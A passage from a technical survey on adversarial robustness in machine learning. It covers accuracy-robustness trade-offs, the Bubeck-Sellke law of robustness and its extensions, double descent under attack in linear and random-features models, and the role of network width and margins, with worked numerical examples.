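The margin condition fails at every radius for this distribution. With the numbers above, the Bayes-optimal rule adds the 10,000 weak features and shifts the sum by 49 in the direction of the strong feature. Before the shift, the sum is normally distributed, with a mean of 300 towards the correct class and a standard deviation of 100. It can take any value, so some examples fall arbitrarily close to the boundary.

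The extent of the failure depends on the radius. At a radius of 0.06, an attacker can change the sum by up to 600, which is enough to change the prediction for more than 99% of examples. At 0.01, the maximum change is 100, which is enough for only about 0.9%. As Yang and colleagues point out, the impossibility result applies only at radii of 2η or more.

The noise in the strong feature is also essential. If that feature always matched the label, the classes would be 2 apart along it, and a robust classifier could be perfectly accurate. *How Benign Is Benign Overfitting* also objects that no classifier can robustly separate the classes in this distribution. The result is therefore compatible with the theorem of Suggala and colleagues, which assumes a margin.

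Yang and colleagues go further and conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification, but the distances they measured do not support so strong a conclusion. In a sample of 50,000 examples from the distribution above, the closest pair with different labels would almost certainly be more than 4 apart in L-infinity distance, because two examples are very likely to differ greatly in at least one of the 10,000 noisy features. The 2ε test requires a distance of only 0.12, so the sample would pass even though no classifier for the population is both highly accurate and robust.

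People's ability to recognise slightly perturbed photographs is better evidence for a margin, since it concerns new images. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile features that people ignore. If so, human robustness shows that a classifier can be robust with good accuracy, but not that it can be robust with the highest possible accuracy. In their tests on MNIST, a linear classifier became more accurate but less robust when it also used weakly informative pixels.

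### A trade-off caused by too little data

A trade-off can also appear when an accurate and robust classifier exists. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) study linear regression without noise, where the true function has no error on either unmodified or perturbed inputs. Like Belkin and colleagues, they choose the smallest-norm solution that fits the training data exactly. They then examine what happens when they add correctly labelled perturbed examples to that data.

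To put numbers on their three-dimensional example, let the true coefficients be (4, 0, 4), and let the only training input be (0, 0, 1), with the value 4. The smallest-norm fit is (0, 0, 4). Adding the input (1, 1, 0), which also has the true value 4, forces the first two coefficients to add up to 4. The smallest-norm fit splits this equally, giving (2, 2, 4).

The additional example brings the first coefficient closer to its true value but moves the second from 0 to 2. If the features are uncorrelated and have average squares of 1 and 10, the average squared error on ordinary inputs rises from 1 × 4² = 16 to 1 × 2² + 10 × 2² = 44. The extra label was correct, but the rule for choosing among exact fits also changed the second coefficient, where an error of the same size adds more to the average. If the additional data determined all three coefficients, the error would disappear.

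The group's earlier paper, *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), uses a staircase as the true function and places most inputs at the centres of the steps. A straight line through a few centres predicts the other centres well. Adversarial training also requires the fitted function to be flat around each training point, which forces a more complicated fit that does badly on steps missing from a small sample. With 40 examples the robust fit is much worse, but with 25,000 it is close to the true staircase. If the true function is flat everywhere, adversarial training helps even with little data.

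### Telling the two causes apart

If the conflict between accuracy and robustness lies in the distribution, the most robust classifier will remain less accurate however many examples it has, but if the conflict comes from learning, the loss of accuracy should shrink towards zero as the dataset grows.

The experiments so far disagree. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when data were scarce, most clearly on MNIST, but lowered it as the training set grew. Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced error in their 2019 MNIST experiment, and attributed the difference from the earlier result to better starting weights. On CIFAR-10, they found that the loss of accuracy shrank with more data. They expect it to vanish eventually, but this is an extrapolation beyond the 50,000 training images available.

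Extrapolation is risky because the effect of more data can change direction. In *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) analysed adversarially trained models on simple classification problems, with adversaries of different strengths. With a weak adversary, more data reduced the models' error on clean inputs. With a medium one, this error followed a double-descent curve as data were added, and with a strong one it started to rise almost immediately.

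Tsipras and colleagues therefore disagree with Yang and colleagues about the data distribution, specifically about whether the most accurate rule for photographs needs features that an attack of the usual size can reverse. The samples measured so far can't settle this. Raghunathan and colleagues accept that an accurate and robust rule exists, and study how hard it is to learn from a limited number of examples.

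## How many parameters a smooth fit requires

Even if the classes are far enough apart for a smooth function to fit the training labels, a network must be large enough to represent that function. In *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020) conjectured that, on most datasets of n examples, any network with one hidden layer of k units that fits the labels perfectly has a Lipschitz constant of at least about √(n/k). Keeping the constant near 1 would therefore take about n units, whereas about n/d units are enough to fit d-dimensional data if the constant can be large. They proved special cases of the conjecture, including datasets with about as many examples as dimensions.

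Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a similar result for a much wider range of models, including deep networks. Under their law of robustness, a smooth fit to n noisy d-dimensional examples needs about nd parameters, whereas about n are usually enough if the fit need not be smooth.

### The law and its assumptions

Bubeck and Sellke measure the squared error of a function f that predicts a label y between −1 and 1. The noise level σ² is the variance of the label at a given input, averaged over inputs, which is the lowest average error any function can have on new data. If the labels are ±1 and a random 10% are wrong, the average label at each input is +0.8 or −0.8, so σ² = 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

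A model fits the data below the noise level if its average training error is at most σ² − a, for some a > 0. With high probability, every such model in the class has a Lipschitz constant L that satisfies

L ≳ (a/σ) · √(nd/p)

Here p is the number of parameters, ≳ means "at least, up to constant and logarithmic factors", and distances are L2. The theorem makes assumptions about the model, the inputs and the labels.

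The model's parameters must be bounded, and a small change in them must cause only a limited change in the output. Neural networks of fixed depth with bounded weights meet this condition. If the parameters were unbounded, a single one with enough digits could encode many functions, and the number of parameters would barely limit what the model could fit. For a network with D layers, the general bound is smaller by a factor of √D, but this factor almost disappears if the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants stays moderate.

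The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which means that every smooth function is nearly constant over most of the data. For a function with Lipschitz constant L and mean m,

Pr( |f(x) − m| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 · exp( −d·t² / (2cL²) )

where c is a constant that depends on the distribution. With c = L = 1 and d = 40, at most 1.3% of inputs can have a value 0.5 or more away from the mean. With d = 400, the share is below 10⁻²¹. Points spread evenly over a sphere satisfy isoperimetry, as do suitably scaled Gaussian data.

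The theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions, which matters for classification. On a single such distribution, a smooth function gives almost the same output for nearly every new input, so it can't separate two equally common classes confidently. If each class has its own distribution, the function can have a different mean on each.

Finally, the labels must contain noise. Otherwise, a small model class might include a smooth function that fits all the data. For an exact fit, a equals σ², so the factor a/σ becomes σ and the bound shrinks to zero as the noise disappears. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) cites an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in the most-cited datasets is inaccurate or mislabelled. With two classes and 3.3% of labels wrong at random, σ is about 0.36, so the bound is about a third of √(nd/p). The bound doesn't apply to a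 model that stops training before it fits the noise.

### Why the number of parameters matters

The idea of the proof is easiest to see for random labels, half of them +1 and half −1. A function f with Lipschitz constant L, chosen before anyone sees the data, cannot have a mean close to both +1 and −1. If the mean is zero or below, f must rise at least 1 above it to output +1. By isoperimetry, the probability of this at a random input is at most 2·exp(−d/(2cL²)).

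To fit the data, f must do this at all n/2 inputs labelled +1. The inputs are independent, so the probabilities multiply, and the chance of a complete fit is roughly exp(−nd/L²), leaving out constants.

Training can choose among many functions after seeing the data. If the class contains N distinguishable functions, the chance that at least one of them fits is at most

N · exp(−nd/L²) = exp( log N − nd/L² )

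This is negligible unless log N is at least about nd/L². Suppose that each of the p parameters has m settings that lead to noticeably different functions. Then N = mᵖ and log N = p·log m, so a fit requires

L ≥ √( nd / (p·log m) )

The assumptions about the parameters make N finite. Bubeck and Sellke cover the class with a finite grid of functions, so that every function in the class is close to one on the grid.

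For approximate fits, the proof splits each label into its average value at that input and a noise term. The training error can fall below the noise variance σ² only if the predictions correlate with the noise terms. Isoperimetry makes such a correlation very unlikely for any single smooth function, and the rest of the argument is the same as for exact fits.

The bound also limits what compression can achieve. If only s of the p parameters are non-zero, s replaces p in the bound, except inside a logarithm. Bubeck and Sellke conclude that distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one, cannot avoid the bound unless the large network is exponentially large.

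### A worked example

With n = 50,000 examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, and an effective dimension d of 40, nd is 2 million. The effective dimension is the number of independent directions in which the data vary, which can be far smaller than the number of pixel values. The table gives √(nd/p) for this case and for d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, ignoring constants, logarithms and the noise factor.

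| Parameters p | d = 40 | d = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 6.3 | 55 |
| 200,000 | 3.2 | 28 |
| 2 million | 1.0 | 8.8 |
| 20 million | 0.3 | 2.8 |

Halving the Lipschitz constant takes four times as many parameters. Two random points on a sphere of radius 1 are about 1.4 apart, so a function that goes from −1 to +1 between them needs a Lipschitz constant of about 1.4. A fit with a constant near 1 is therefore about as smooth as the labels allow.

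The ignored factors are substantial. If each parameter has 1,000 distinguishable settings, log m is about 6.9, and the argument above requires about 290,000 parameters for L = 1 instead of 2 million. The formal theorem also requires n·a² to be at least 10,000·k·log(8k/δ), where k is the number of distributions in the mixture and δ is the allowed probability of failure. With one distribution for each of ten classes and δ = 0.1, n would have to exceed 668,000. The numbers in the table therefore illustrate how the bound scales and are not guarantees for CIFAR-10.

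Bubeck and Sellke also show that the scaling cannot be improved much. On a sphere in many dimensions, random training points are almost certainly at least 1 apart. A model with n(d + 1) parameters can store all n points and their labels, and surround each point with a bump that equals the label at the point and falls smoothly to zero at a distance of 1. The sum of the bumps fits every label with a Lipschitz constant that does not grow with n or d. For a smaller p, the model can first project the points onto p/n dimensions, which brings them closer together and raises the Lipschitz constant to about √(nd/p).

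### Estimates for MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with an MNIST experiment by Mądry and colleagues, who adversarially trained networks of increasing width. Robust accuracy rose from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at around 3 million. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so if its effective dimension is between 15 and 150, nd is between about 1 million and 10 million. A rule of one parameter per image would give only about 60,000.

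They call the comparison highly speculative and list several difficulties:

- Nobody knows the right effective dimension. Published estimates for MNIST are slightly above 10, but they may not measure the property that isoperimetry depends on.
- The noise level of MNIST is unclear. They treat it as the error of a reasonably good model, a couple of per cent.
- The law relates training error to the Lipschitz constant, but the experiment measured robust accuracy on test images.
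- The law uses L2 distances, and the experiment used an L-infinity attack.

The jump in accuracy also came at a parameter count below the predicted range. This doesn't contradict the law, because at an effective dimension of 15, a network with 200,000 parameters could have a Lipschitz constant of about 2. But a prediction that spans a factor of ten and ignores constants is hard to refute.

"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" estimates that a smooth fit to ImageNet requires 10 billion to 100 billion parameters. The estimate uses 14 million images with about 200,000 values each and assumes an effective dimension roughly 100 times smaller than that. Robustly trained networks at the time had 100 million to 1 billion parameters, so the paper raises the possibility that robust ImageNet models did not yet exist simply because the networks were too small.

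That conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumed dimension. Bubeck and Sellke mention a published estimate of about 40 for ImageNet, which would give 14 million × 40 = 560 million parameters, within the size range of existing networks at the time. They have a reason to assume a higher dimension, because data concentrated in a small region behave as if they had more dimensions. A d-dimensional sphere of radius r acts like one of dimension d/r², so the radius would have to be about 0.14 for 40 dimensions to act like 2,000. No measurement shows whether ImageNet has this structure.

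### Data without isoperimetry

Real images may not satisfy isoperimetry at all. Wu and colleagues drop this assumption and require only that the inputs lie within a distance of 1 from the origin. In their version of the concentration inequality, the dimension d disappears from the exponent, and the same counting argument gives

L ≳ a · √(n/p)

For 50,000 examples, this bound falls to about 1 at 50,000 parameters, whatever the dimension. Wu and colleagues conclude that moderate overparametrisation, with p of order n, may be enough for a smooth fit. They acknowledge that their result gives a necessary condition, not a sufficient one. Because the bound has to hold for every distribution, it cannot exceed what the easiest one requires. A smooth fit to data that satisfy isoperimetry still requires about nd parameters.

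As support, they point out that networks with about 1 million parameters can fit CIFAR-10 robustly. That is about 20 times the number of examples, which the original law would also suggest if the effective dimension were 20. Using this observation to choose between the two bounds would require measuring the dimension independently.

Their other bound holds for models of any size:

L ≳ a · n^(1/d)

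As more points fill a bounded space, some of them must lie close together, and fitting their noise requires steep changes. In 40 dimensions the effect is slight. For 50,000 examples, n^(1/d) is about 1.3, and doubling it would take 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) times as many examples. In few dimensions, it grows much faster with the number of examples. Wu and colleagues suggest using fewer examples or adding input dimensions when a dataset is very large for its dimension. But the bound concerns models that fit the noise, so a model that doesn't fit it can use more data without needing these steep changes.

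### Classification losses and distance to the boundary

Bubeck and Sellke's main theorem uses squared error, while most classifiers are trained with cross-entropy. *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness* (Das, Batra and Srivastava, 2024) extends the theorem to a family of losses for which the best prediction is the average label at each input. This family includes cross-entropy, for which the average labels are class probabilities.

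The noise level is then the lowest average cross-entropy that any classifier can reach. If 3.3% of labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over the nine other classes, the noise level is about 0.22. Networks that fit their training data almost exactly, such as the CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues, have a training loss far below that.

With K classes, the bound has the same form as before but is smaller by a factor of K. It applies to the network's scores before the network converts them into probabilities. Das and colleagues must assume that every class has probability at least α at every input, so even a clear photograph of a cat must have some chance of being labeled "truck". α can be tiny, because the required number of examples grows only with the square of log α.

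The Lipschitz constant is also a poor measure for classifiers, because it changes whenever the scores are rescaled. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, therefore replaced the Lipschitz constant with S, the average L2 distance from an input to the decision boundary. Consider a finite class of classifiers whose best member has an error rate R*. If a classifier in the class has a training error of at most R* − a, then for large d and p ≥ n,

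S ≲ (1/a) · √( p / (nd) )

where p is now the logarithm of the number of classifiers. This matches the law for smooth functions turned upside down: with too few parameters, a classifier that fits the noise must on average be close to its boundary. For models with continuous parameters, von Berg and colleagues prove a version that uses the average score gap divided by the Lipschitz constant.

The restriction is weaker than it looks when all the data come from one isoperimetric distribution. The signed distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, is a function with Lipschitz constant 1. For most inputs, it must stay within about 1/√d of its mean, so if the two classes are equally common, S is at most of order 1/√d for a classifier of any size. Larger distances are possible only when the data come from a mixture, and von Berg and colleagues state that their results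 extend to mixtures.

### From a smooth fit to robust predictions

A small Lipschitz constant on its own doesn't imply robust accuracy. The sum of bumps on the sphere fits every training label smoothly, but a new point is almost certainly at least 1 away from every training point. The function is zero there, so it doesn't predict the new point's label.

A large Lipschitz constant also does not rule out robust accuracy, since the function may be steep only far from the data. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit all the labels while its average squared slope is exponentially small. The law therefore sets no useful lower limit on average slopes, such as those Gamba and colleagues measured across the interpolation threshold.

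Bubeck and Sellke called the relation between smooth fitting and robust test error a "fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, took it up for squared error. They start from a model with Lipschitz constant L and an average training error R̂. An attack of radius ε can change a prediction by at most L·ε, so the average training error under attack is at most (√R̂ + L·ε)². On new data, the error under attack is at least σ², since even the error without an attack cannot be lower. The difference between test and training error under attack is therefore

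gap ≥ σ² − ( √R̂ + L·ε )²

If 10% of the labels are wrong and the fit is exact, then σ² = 0.36 and R̂ = 0. At ε = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.35 for L = 1 and at least 0.27 for L = 3. The formula gives no information when L is 6 or more.

The guaranteed gap is largest for the smoothest functions because a smooth exact fit has almost no error under attack on the training set, while nobody can predict the noise in new labels. This gap comes from fitting noise and exists without an attack too, so it isn't evidence that smoothness harms robustness. Showing that smoothness makes a model robust on new data would require an upper limit on its test error under attack, and More and colleagues prove only lower limits.

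They then ask what the gap implies for L. Over all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, they recover the n^(1/d) bound of Wu and colleagues. Over only those with limited error under attack, they obtain a bound that also depends on the attack radius, but it never exceeds the order n^(1/d) bound that already applied to every function that fits below the noise level.

The second bound is also uninformative at realistic sample sizes. It requires a to be larger than 2C·n^(−1/d), where C is an unspecified constant that depends on the dimension. Even if C were 1, the bound would need about 10³⁰ examples to apply to an exact fit with 10% wrong labels in 40 dimensions. Neither bound contains the number of parameters, and More and colleagues report no experiments, so their results do not connect model size with robust test accuracy.

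### Whether larger networks end up smoother

The law is proved by counting the functions a network could represent, without considering which of them training would produce. In the worked example, raising p from 200,000 to 2 million lowers the minimum Lipschitz constant from 3.2 to 1, but training could produce a constant of 100 at either size. Yang and colleagues compared standard and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and found that networks of the same size can differ greatly in smoothness.

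von Berg and colleagues measured what standard training produces as networks grow. They trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers, between 128 and 2,048 units wide, on CIFAR-10, and convolutional networks with widths from 128 to 1,024. All the networks they kept had reached at least 99% training accuracy, so almost all of the comparison lies at or beyond the interpolation threshold. For each image, they increased the attack radius until the prediction changed, then averaged these radii.

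The average distance to the boundary rose with width in both kinds of network, though the gains levelled off. It also rose on MNIST in networks whose units output only 0 or 1. This distance measures how far an input must move before the network's prediction changes, whether or not that prediction was correct, so better clean accuracy does not automatically increase it. The true distances may be smaller than those reported, because an attack can miss a closer boundary. The fully connected networks also classified only about half of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly.

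In a further test on artificial Gaussian data, width helped less when von Berg and colleagues made the data less concentrated, as would be expected from a law based on isoperimetry. The theorem still gives only an upper limit on the average distance. Von Berg and colleagues leave open whether gradient descent tends to find classifiers with distant boundaries, which would explain why the wider networks moved towards that limit.

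## What solvable models say about the solution that training finds

In linear regression and some simple networks, researchers can calculate the trained function, or at least bounds on it, and work out how it responds to an attack. Some of these models become more robust as they grow, and others become less robust. Whether robustness rises or falls depends on which quantity grows, which norm limits the attack, and whether the model fits its training data exactly.

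### A formula for attacks on linear regression

A linear regression model takes an input x with p features and predicts x·β, where β is a list of p coefficients. A perturbation δ changes the prediction by δ·β, so the largest change within an attack radius of ε is ε‖β‖*, where ‖β‖* is the dual norm of the coefficients. For an L2 attack, the dual norm is the L2 norm. For an L-infinity attack, it is the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values), because the attacker can move every feature by ε in the most harmful direction.

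The attacker chooses the direction that adds to the existing error, so the worst-case squared error at a point with the true value y is

(|y − x·β| + ε‖β‖*)²

Suppose the coefficients are 3 and 4, the prediction is already off by 1, and ε = 0.1. Their L2 norm is 5 and their L1 norm is 7, so the squared error rises from 1 to 2.25 under an L2 attack and to 2.89 under an L-infinity attack.

Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, use this formula to separate two effects of model size. They show that the average error under attack is always between one and two times

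standard risk + ε²‖β‖*²

A larger model can therefore become more robust by predicting better or by having smaller coefficients. A neural network's slope varies with the input, so a similar formula with the Lipschitz constant gives only an upper limit on the error.

### Double descent under attack

When there are more features than training examples, many coefficient vectors β fit the data exactly. Gradient descent from zero leads to the one with the smallest L2 norm. That norm can peak at the interpolation threshold, where the number of features p equals the number of examples n and only one exact fit remains. At that threshold, random training inputs vary little in some directions, but the model must still fit the label noise there. If the inputs vary by only 0.01 along a direction and the noise to be fitted is 0.1, the coefficient in that direction must be about 10.

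Beyond the threshold, adding a feature can't increase the smallest norm that fits the training data, because the old fit is still available with a coefficient of zero on the new feature. Usually the smallest norm decreases, because the model can spread the fit over more features.

For independent features with variance 1, Ribeiro and Schön take the exact limits from earlier work by Hastie and colleagues. Let r² be the squared norm of the true coefficients and σ² the variance of the label noise. For large n and p, with γ = p/n, the squared norm of the fitted coefficients is

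- r² + σ²·γ/(1 − γ) below the threshold (γ < 1)
- r²/γ + σ²/(γ − 1) above it (γ > 1)

The table uses r² = 2 and σ² = 1. The last two columns are for L2 attacks and use a formula for Gaussian inputs from *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020).

| Features per example | Standard risk | Squared L2 norm | Risk under attack, ε = 0.5 | Risk under attack, ε = 2 |
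|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 14.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.7 | 21.8 |
| 0.9 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 21.1 | 87.5 |
| 1.1 | 11.2 | 11.8 | 23.3 | 95.1 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 18.8 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 7.2 |

The risk under attack peaks near the threshold and then falls. At ε = 2, the largest model in the table is the most robust, even though the smallest has a much lower standard risk.

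However, a model that always predicts zero has a risk of 3 at every radius, lower than the largest model's 3.7 and 7.2. The fitted coefficients approach zero as p grows, because the total signal stays fixed while only about n/p of it can be learned from n examples. In this model, the second descent under attack comes from predictions shrinking toward zero. This follows from assuming that every feature direction is equally important.

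Ribeiro and Schön also study data in which adding features improves the predictions. Each feature is a noisy measurement of the same 20 hidden quantities, so having more features makes it possible to estimate those quantities more accurately. With 200 training examples, both the standard risk and the risk under an L2 attack kept falling as features were added beyond the threshold. The results for L-infinity attacks depended on how the features were scaled.

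### Why added features can help or hurt

The effect of scaling is easiest to see when all p features equal the same number s and the correct prediction is also s. The coefficients must then add up to 1. The solution with the smallest L2 norm gives each feature a coefficient of 1/p, so its L2 norm is √(p · 1/p²) = 1/√p and its L1 norm is 1.

Now divide each feature by √p, which keeps the L2 length of the whole input constant as p grows. The coefficients must add up to √p to give the same prediction, so each one becomes 1/√p. The L2 norm is then 1 and the L1 norm is √p. Multiplying these norms by ε gives the largest change an attacker can cause:

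| Value of each feature | L2 attack | L-infinity attack |
|---|---|---|
| s | ε/√p | ε |
| s/√p | ε | ε√p |

With 10,000 features and ε = 0.01, the four entries are 0.0001, 0.01, 0.01 and 1. The model makes the same predictions on unmodified inputs in every case.

An L2 attacker has a fixed total budget to divide among the features. Adding features of the same size increases the input's L2 norm but not this budget. An L-infinity attacker can change every feature by ε, however many there are. If the features shrink, the same ε is a larger fraction of each.

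Ribeiro and Schön give a similar example with noisy features, adapted from Tsipras and colleagues. As the number of features grows, the standard risk goes to zero while the risk under an L-infinity attack grows without limit. They point out that such examples pair an L-infinity attack with features scaled to keep the L2 length constant, a mismatch often hidden in the argument. In their experiment with 20 latent variables, the L-infinity risk grew roughly in proportion to the number of features under this scaling, but stayed almost constant when they scaled the features so that the largest typically had size 1.

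For independent features of fixed size, experiments suggest that the L1 norm of the smallest exact fit stays about constant as p grows, while the L2 norm shrinks. The L1 claim rests on a conjecture about random projections that has been tested numerically but not proved.

The type of regularisation matters too. With the L2 norm of the input held constant, ridge regression, which penalises the squared L2 norm of the coefficients, did not stop their L1 norm from growing. Penalising the L1 norm stopped the growth, as did adversarial training against L-infinity attacks.

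In all of these examples, adding parameters also adds input features, which gives the attacker more to perturb. Widening a neural network leaves the input unchanged, so the examples are closer to an increase in image resolution than to the experiments on width.

### Random features with a fixed input

In *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, Hassani and Javanmard (2022) separate model size from input size by studying random-features regression. Their network has a random, fixed first layer, like the one Belkin and colleagues used, so the number of hidden units N can grow while the input dimension d stays the same. The true function is linear, with a coefficient vector of L2 norm 1, and the labels contain noise with variance τ².

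They train the model adversarially against L2 attacks and derive an exact formula for its risk under attack when N, n and d are all large. Simulations with d = 100 and n = 300 closely match the formula. With a radius close to zero, they recover ordinary double descent: the risk peaks at N = n and is lowest for an infinitely wide model. At larger radii, the peak moves to wider models, and width can be harmful:

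- With three examples per input dimension, no label noise and a radius of up to 0.5, the best width is finite but larger than n. Beyond it, the risk rises.
- With a radius of 0.1 and 100 or more examples per input dimension, the risk rises over the whole range of widths in one of the noise settings they plot.
- With a radius of 1 or more, the trained model does worse at every width than one that always predicts zero.

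The results at large radii are weak evidence about width, because attacks that large change the correct answer. Moving an input by 1 along the true coefficients changes the true function by 1, which equals its standard deviation. By the linear attack formula, the true function has an average risk of about 2.6 under this attack when τ² = 0.5, compared with 1.5 for always predicting zero. Suggala and colleagues objected to counting such perturbations as errors.

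The noiseless results at a radius of 0.5 are more informative because the true function has a risk of only 0.25, compared with 1 for the zero prediction. A robust solution therefore exists, but beyond some width, widening the model moves the trained solution further from it. Hassani and Javanmard suggest that fitting the training points exactly can conflict with fitting the regions around them. Their analysis assumes a linear target, a random first layer and adversarial training, so it doesn't contradict experiments in which wider networks are more robust after standard training of all layers.

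### Adversarially trained linear models

In their earlier work on linear regression, Javanmard and colleagues found that standard risk also shows double descent after adversarial training. For small attack radii, the peak is near one feature per example, and it moves towards larger models as the radius grows. The attack formula helps explain this shift because it implies that training against an attack penalizes the norm of the coefficients, which discourages an exact fit.

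Such a penalty can help when data are scarce. With more features than examples, moderate adversarial training lowered the standard risk, but with ten examples per feature, the standard risk started to rise at much smaller perturbation radii.

Some trade-off between standard risk and risk under attack remains even with unlimited data. Suppose the true coefficients have a norm of 1, the noise variance is 1 and the attack radius is 0.5. The coefficients that minimise the risk under attack are about 52% of the true ones. They reduce that risk from 2.05 to 1.76 but raise the standard risk from 1.00 to 1.23. The trade-off arises because every perturbation along β changes the prediction, and regression has no equivalent of an empty region between classes. The margin theorem of Suggala and colleagues concerns classification, so it doesn't apply here.

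One model that Min and colleagues analysed shows why more data can raise the error on unmodified inputs. Each input has a label y, which is 1 or −1, and a single feature x, where y·x has mean μ and standard deviation σ. The loss is −y·w·x, and the weight w must lie between −1 and 1. An attacker who can shift x by ε reduces the feature's average benefit by ε. Adversarial training therefore sets w to 1 or −1 if the training average of y·x is further than ε from zero, and to 0 otherwise.

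With μ = 1, σ = 2 and an attack radius of ε = 1.2, the average weight is about 0.41 after 4 examples, 0.16 after 100 and 0.001 after 1,000. In small samples, the feature's training average is sometimes above the attack radius by chance, and the model then uses the feature. With enough data, the average settles near 1, below the attack radius, and the model ignores the feature. The average loss on unmodified inputs therefore rises from −0.41 to almost zero.

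The result holds only if the attack is strong enough to cancel the feature. The same calculation shows that for every radius below μ, the loss falls steadily as data are added, because more data make the average more likely to exceed ε and less likely to fall below −ε. The double descent that Min and colleagues report for a radius just below μ is therefore doubtful in this model.

### Width, depth and initial weights

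Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, examined networks trained without adversarial examples and measured how much the output changes, on average, under a small random perturbation. To a first approximation, this change is proportional to the network's slope at the input, so it also indicates how much an L2 attack could change the output.

Most of their theory concerns lazy training, in which the weights of a very wide network fit the data while barely moving from their random starting values. For a network with L layers, m units per hidden layer, d input values and o outputs, one of their upper bounds on the sensitivity is, up to a constant factor,

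√(L³m/d) · exp(−m/L³) + √(o/d)

This holds for He initialisation, a common choice of random starting weights that keeps signals at about the same size from layer to layer. As the width m grows, the square root in the first term rises and the exponential falls. If we ignore unknown constants, the bound peaks at m = L³/2, which is 32 units for four layers and 500 for ten, and then falls towards √(o/d).

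This peak can't be the interpolation threshold, because the bound doesn't depend on the number of training examples, although Zhu and colleagues describe the peak as the change from too few parameters to more than enough. The bound is also only an upper limit, so the sensitivity itself could behave differently. In their MNIST experiments, Zhu and colleagues trained fully connected networks with 2 to 10 layers and widths from 16 to 16,384. Sensitivity rose and then fell with width at every depth, much like the curves that Gamba and colleagues measured across the interpolation threshold.

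The effect of depth depends on the starting weights. With He initialisation, the bound grows with depth. With LeCun initialisation, which uses smaller starting weights, the bound shrinks with depth because of an additional factor of (√2/2)^(L−2), which is 1/16 for ten layers. Sensitivity followed the same pattern in experiments.

A lower slope does not necessarily mean a greater distance to the decision boundary. Zhu and colleagues use ReLU networks, in which each hidden unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, and their networks have no thresholds. Doubling the input to such a network doubles its output, and therefore

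f(x) = ∇f(x) · x

Every input also has length 1, so an output can never be larger than the slope at that input. If the slope falls to a sixteenth of its value, the largest possible output does too, and rescaling the outputs doesn't move the decision boundaries. LeCun initialisation may therefore make deep networks less sensitive without making their predictions harder to change.

The same identity limits their result for two-layer networks whose weights start very small and change a lot during training, which they call non-lazy training. They prove that sensitivity falls towards zero as the width grows, but only early in training. A slope near zero forces the outputs to be near zero too, so the wide networks covered by the theorem have not yet fitted their labels.

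Starting weights can also affect robustness directly. In Theorem 7 of Suggala and colleagues, weights on unused features keep their random initial values, which an attacker can exploit. Results about lazy training depend heavily on the choice of starting weights, because a network that hardly changes during training keeps many properties of its random start.

### The largest normalised margin

Another approach asks which of the functions that fit the data the training procedure prefers. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Regularization Matters*, analyse the normalised margin, which compares the scores with the size of the weights. Consider a two-layer ReLU network without thresholds,

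f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ · max(0, wⱼ·x)

with labels y of +1 or −1. If ‖θ‖² is the sum of all its squared weights, its normalised margin is

M(θ) = (smallest value of y·f(x) on the training set) / ‖θ‖²

Multiplying all the weights by 10 multiplies both the scores and ‖θ‖² by 100, so scaling up the weights does not raise M(θ).

Let M*ₘ be the largest normalised margin that any network with m hidden units can reach. A network with m + 1 units can copy the best network with m units and set the weights of the additional unit to zero. Its scores and ‖θ‖² stay the same, and therefore

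M*ₘ₊₁ ≥ M*ₘ

The best normalised margin can't shrink as a network gets wider, for the same reason that adding features can't increase the smallest norm of an exact fit in linear regression.

This result applies to trained networks only if training finds the largest possible margin. Wei and colleagues show that the margin at the global minimum of the logistic loss approaches this maximum as weight decay becomes very weak. But gradient descent may stop at a different solution, in which case a wider network could have a smaller margin than a narrower one.

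The normalised margin gives some protection against L2 attacks. The slope of the network is at most the sum of |vⱼ|·‖wⱼ‖, which is at most ‖θ‖²/2 because 2ab ≤ a² + b². Each training point's distance from the boundary is at least its score divided by the maximum slope, so it is at least 2M(θ). If training reaches the best margin, this guaranteed distance cannot shrink as the network gets wider.

However, the guaranteed distance can be much smaller than the true distance to the boundary. A network may need large weights to build a complicated function, even one that is nearly flat around the data. Maximising M(θ) can then favour a different network that has a better guarantee but whose boundary is much closer to the data.

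### A large margin with a nearby boundary

The difference can be large, as a small example shows. The example has 1,000 training inputs in 1,000 dimensions, split evenly between two classes. The inputs are all at right angles to one another, and each has length √1,000, or about 31.6. Any two are therefore about 44.7 apart, which leaves plenty of room between the classes.

One network that fits the labels has only two hidden units, one for the positive examples and one for the negative examples. Each unit outputs 1 for every example in its class and 0 for the rest. A second network has one hidden unit for every example. Each unit has a threshold, so it switches on only when the input is close enough to its own example.

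| Network | Sum of squared weights | Guaranteed distance 2M | Actual distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two shared units | 2.8 | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| One thresholded unit per example | 126 | 0.016 | at least 15.8 |

The network with 1,000 units is much more robust, but its normalised margin is about 45 times smaller. Counting the thresholds as weights would make the margin even smaller.

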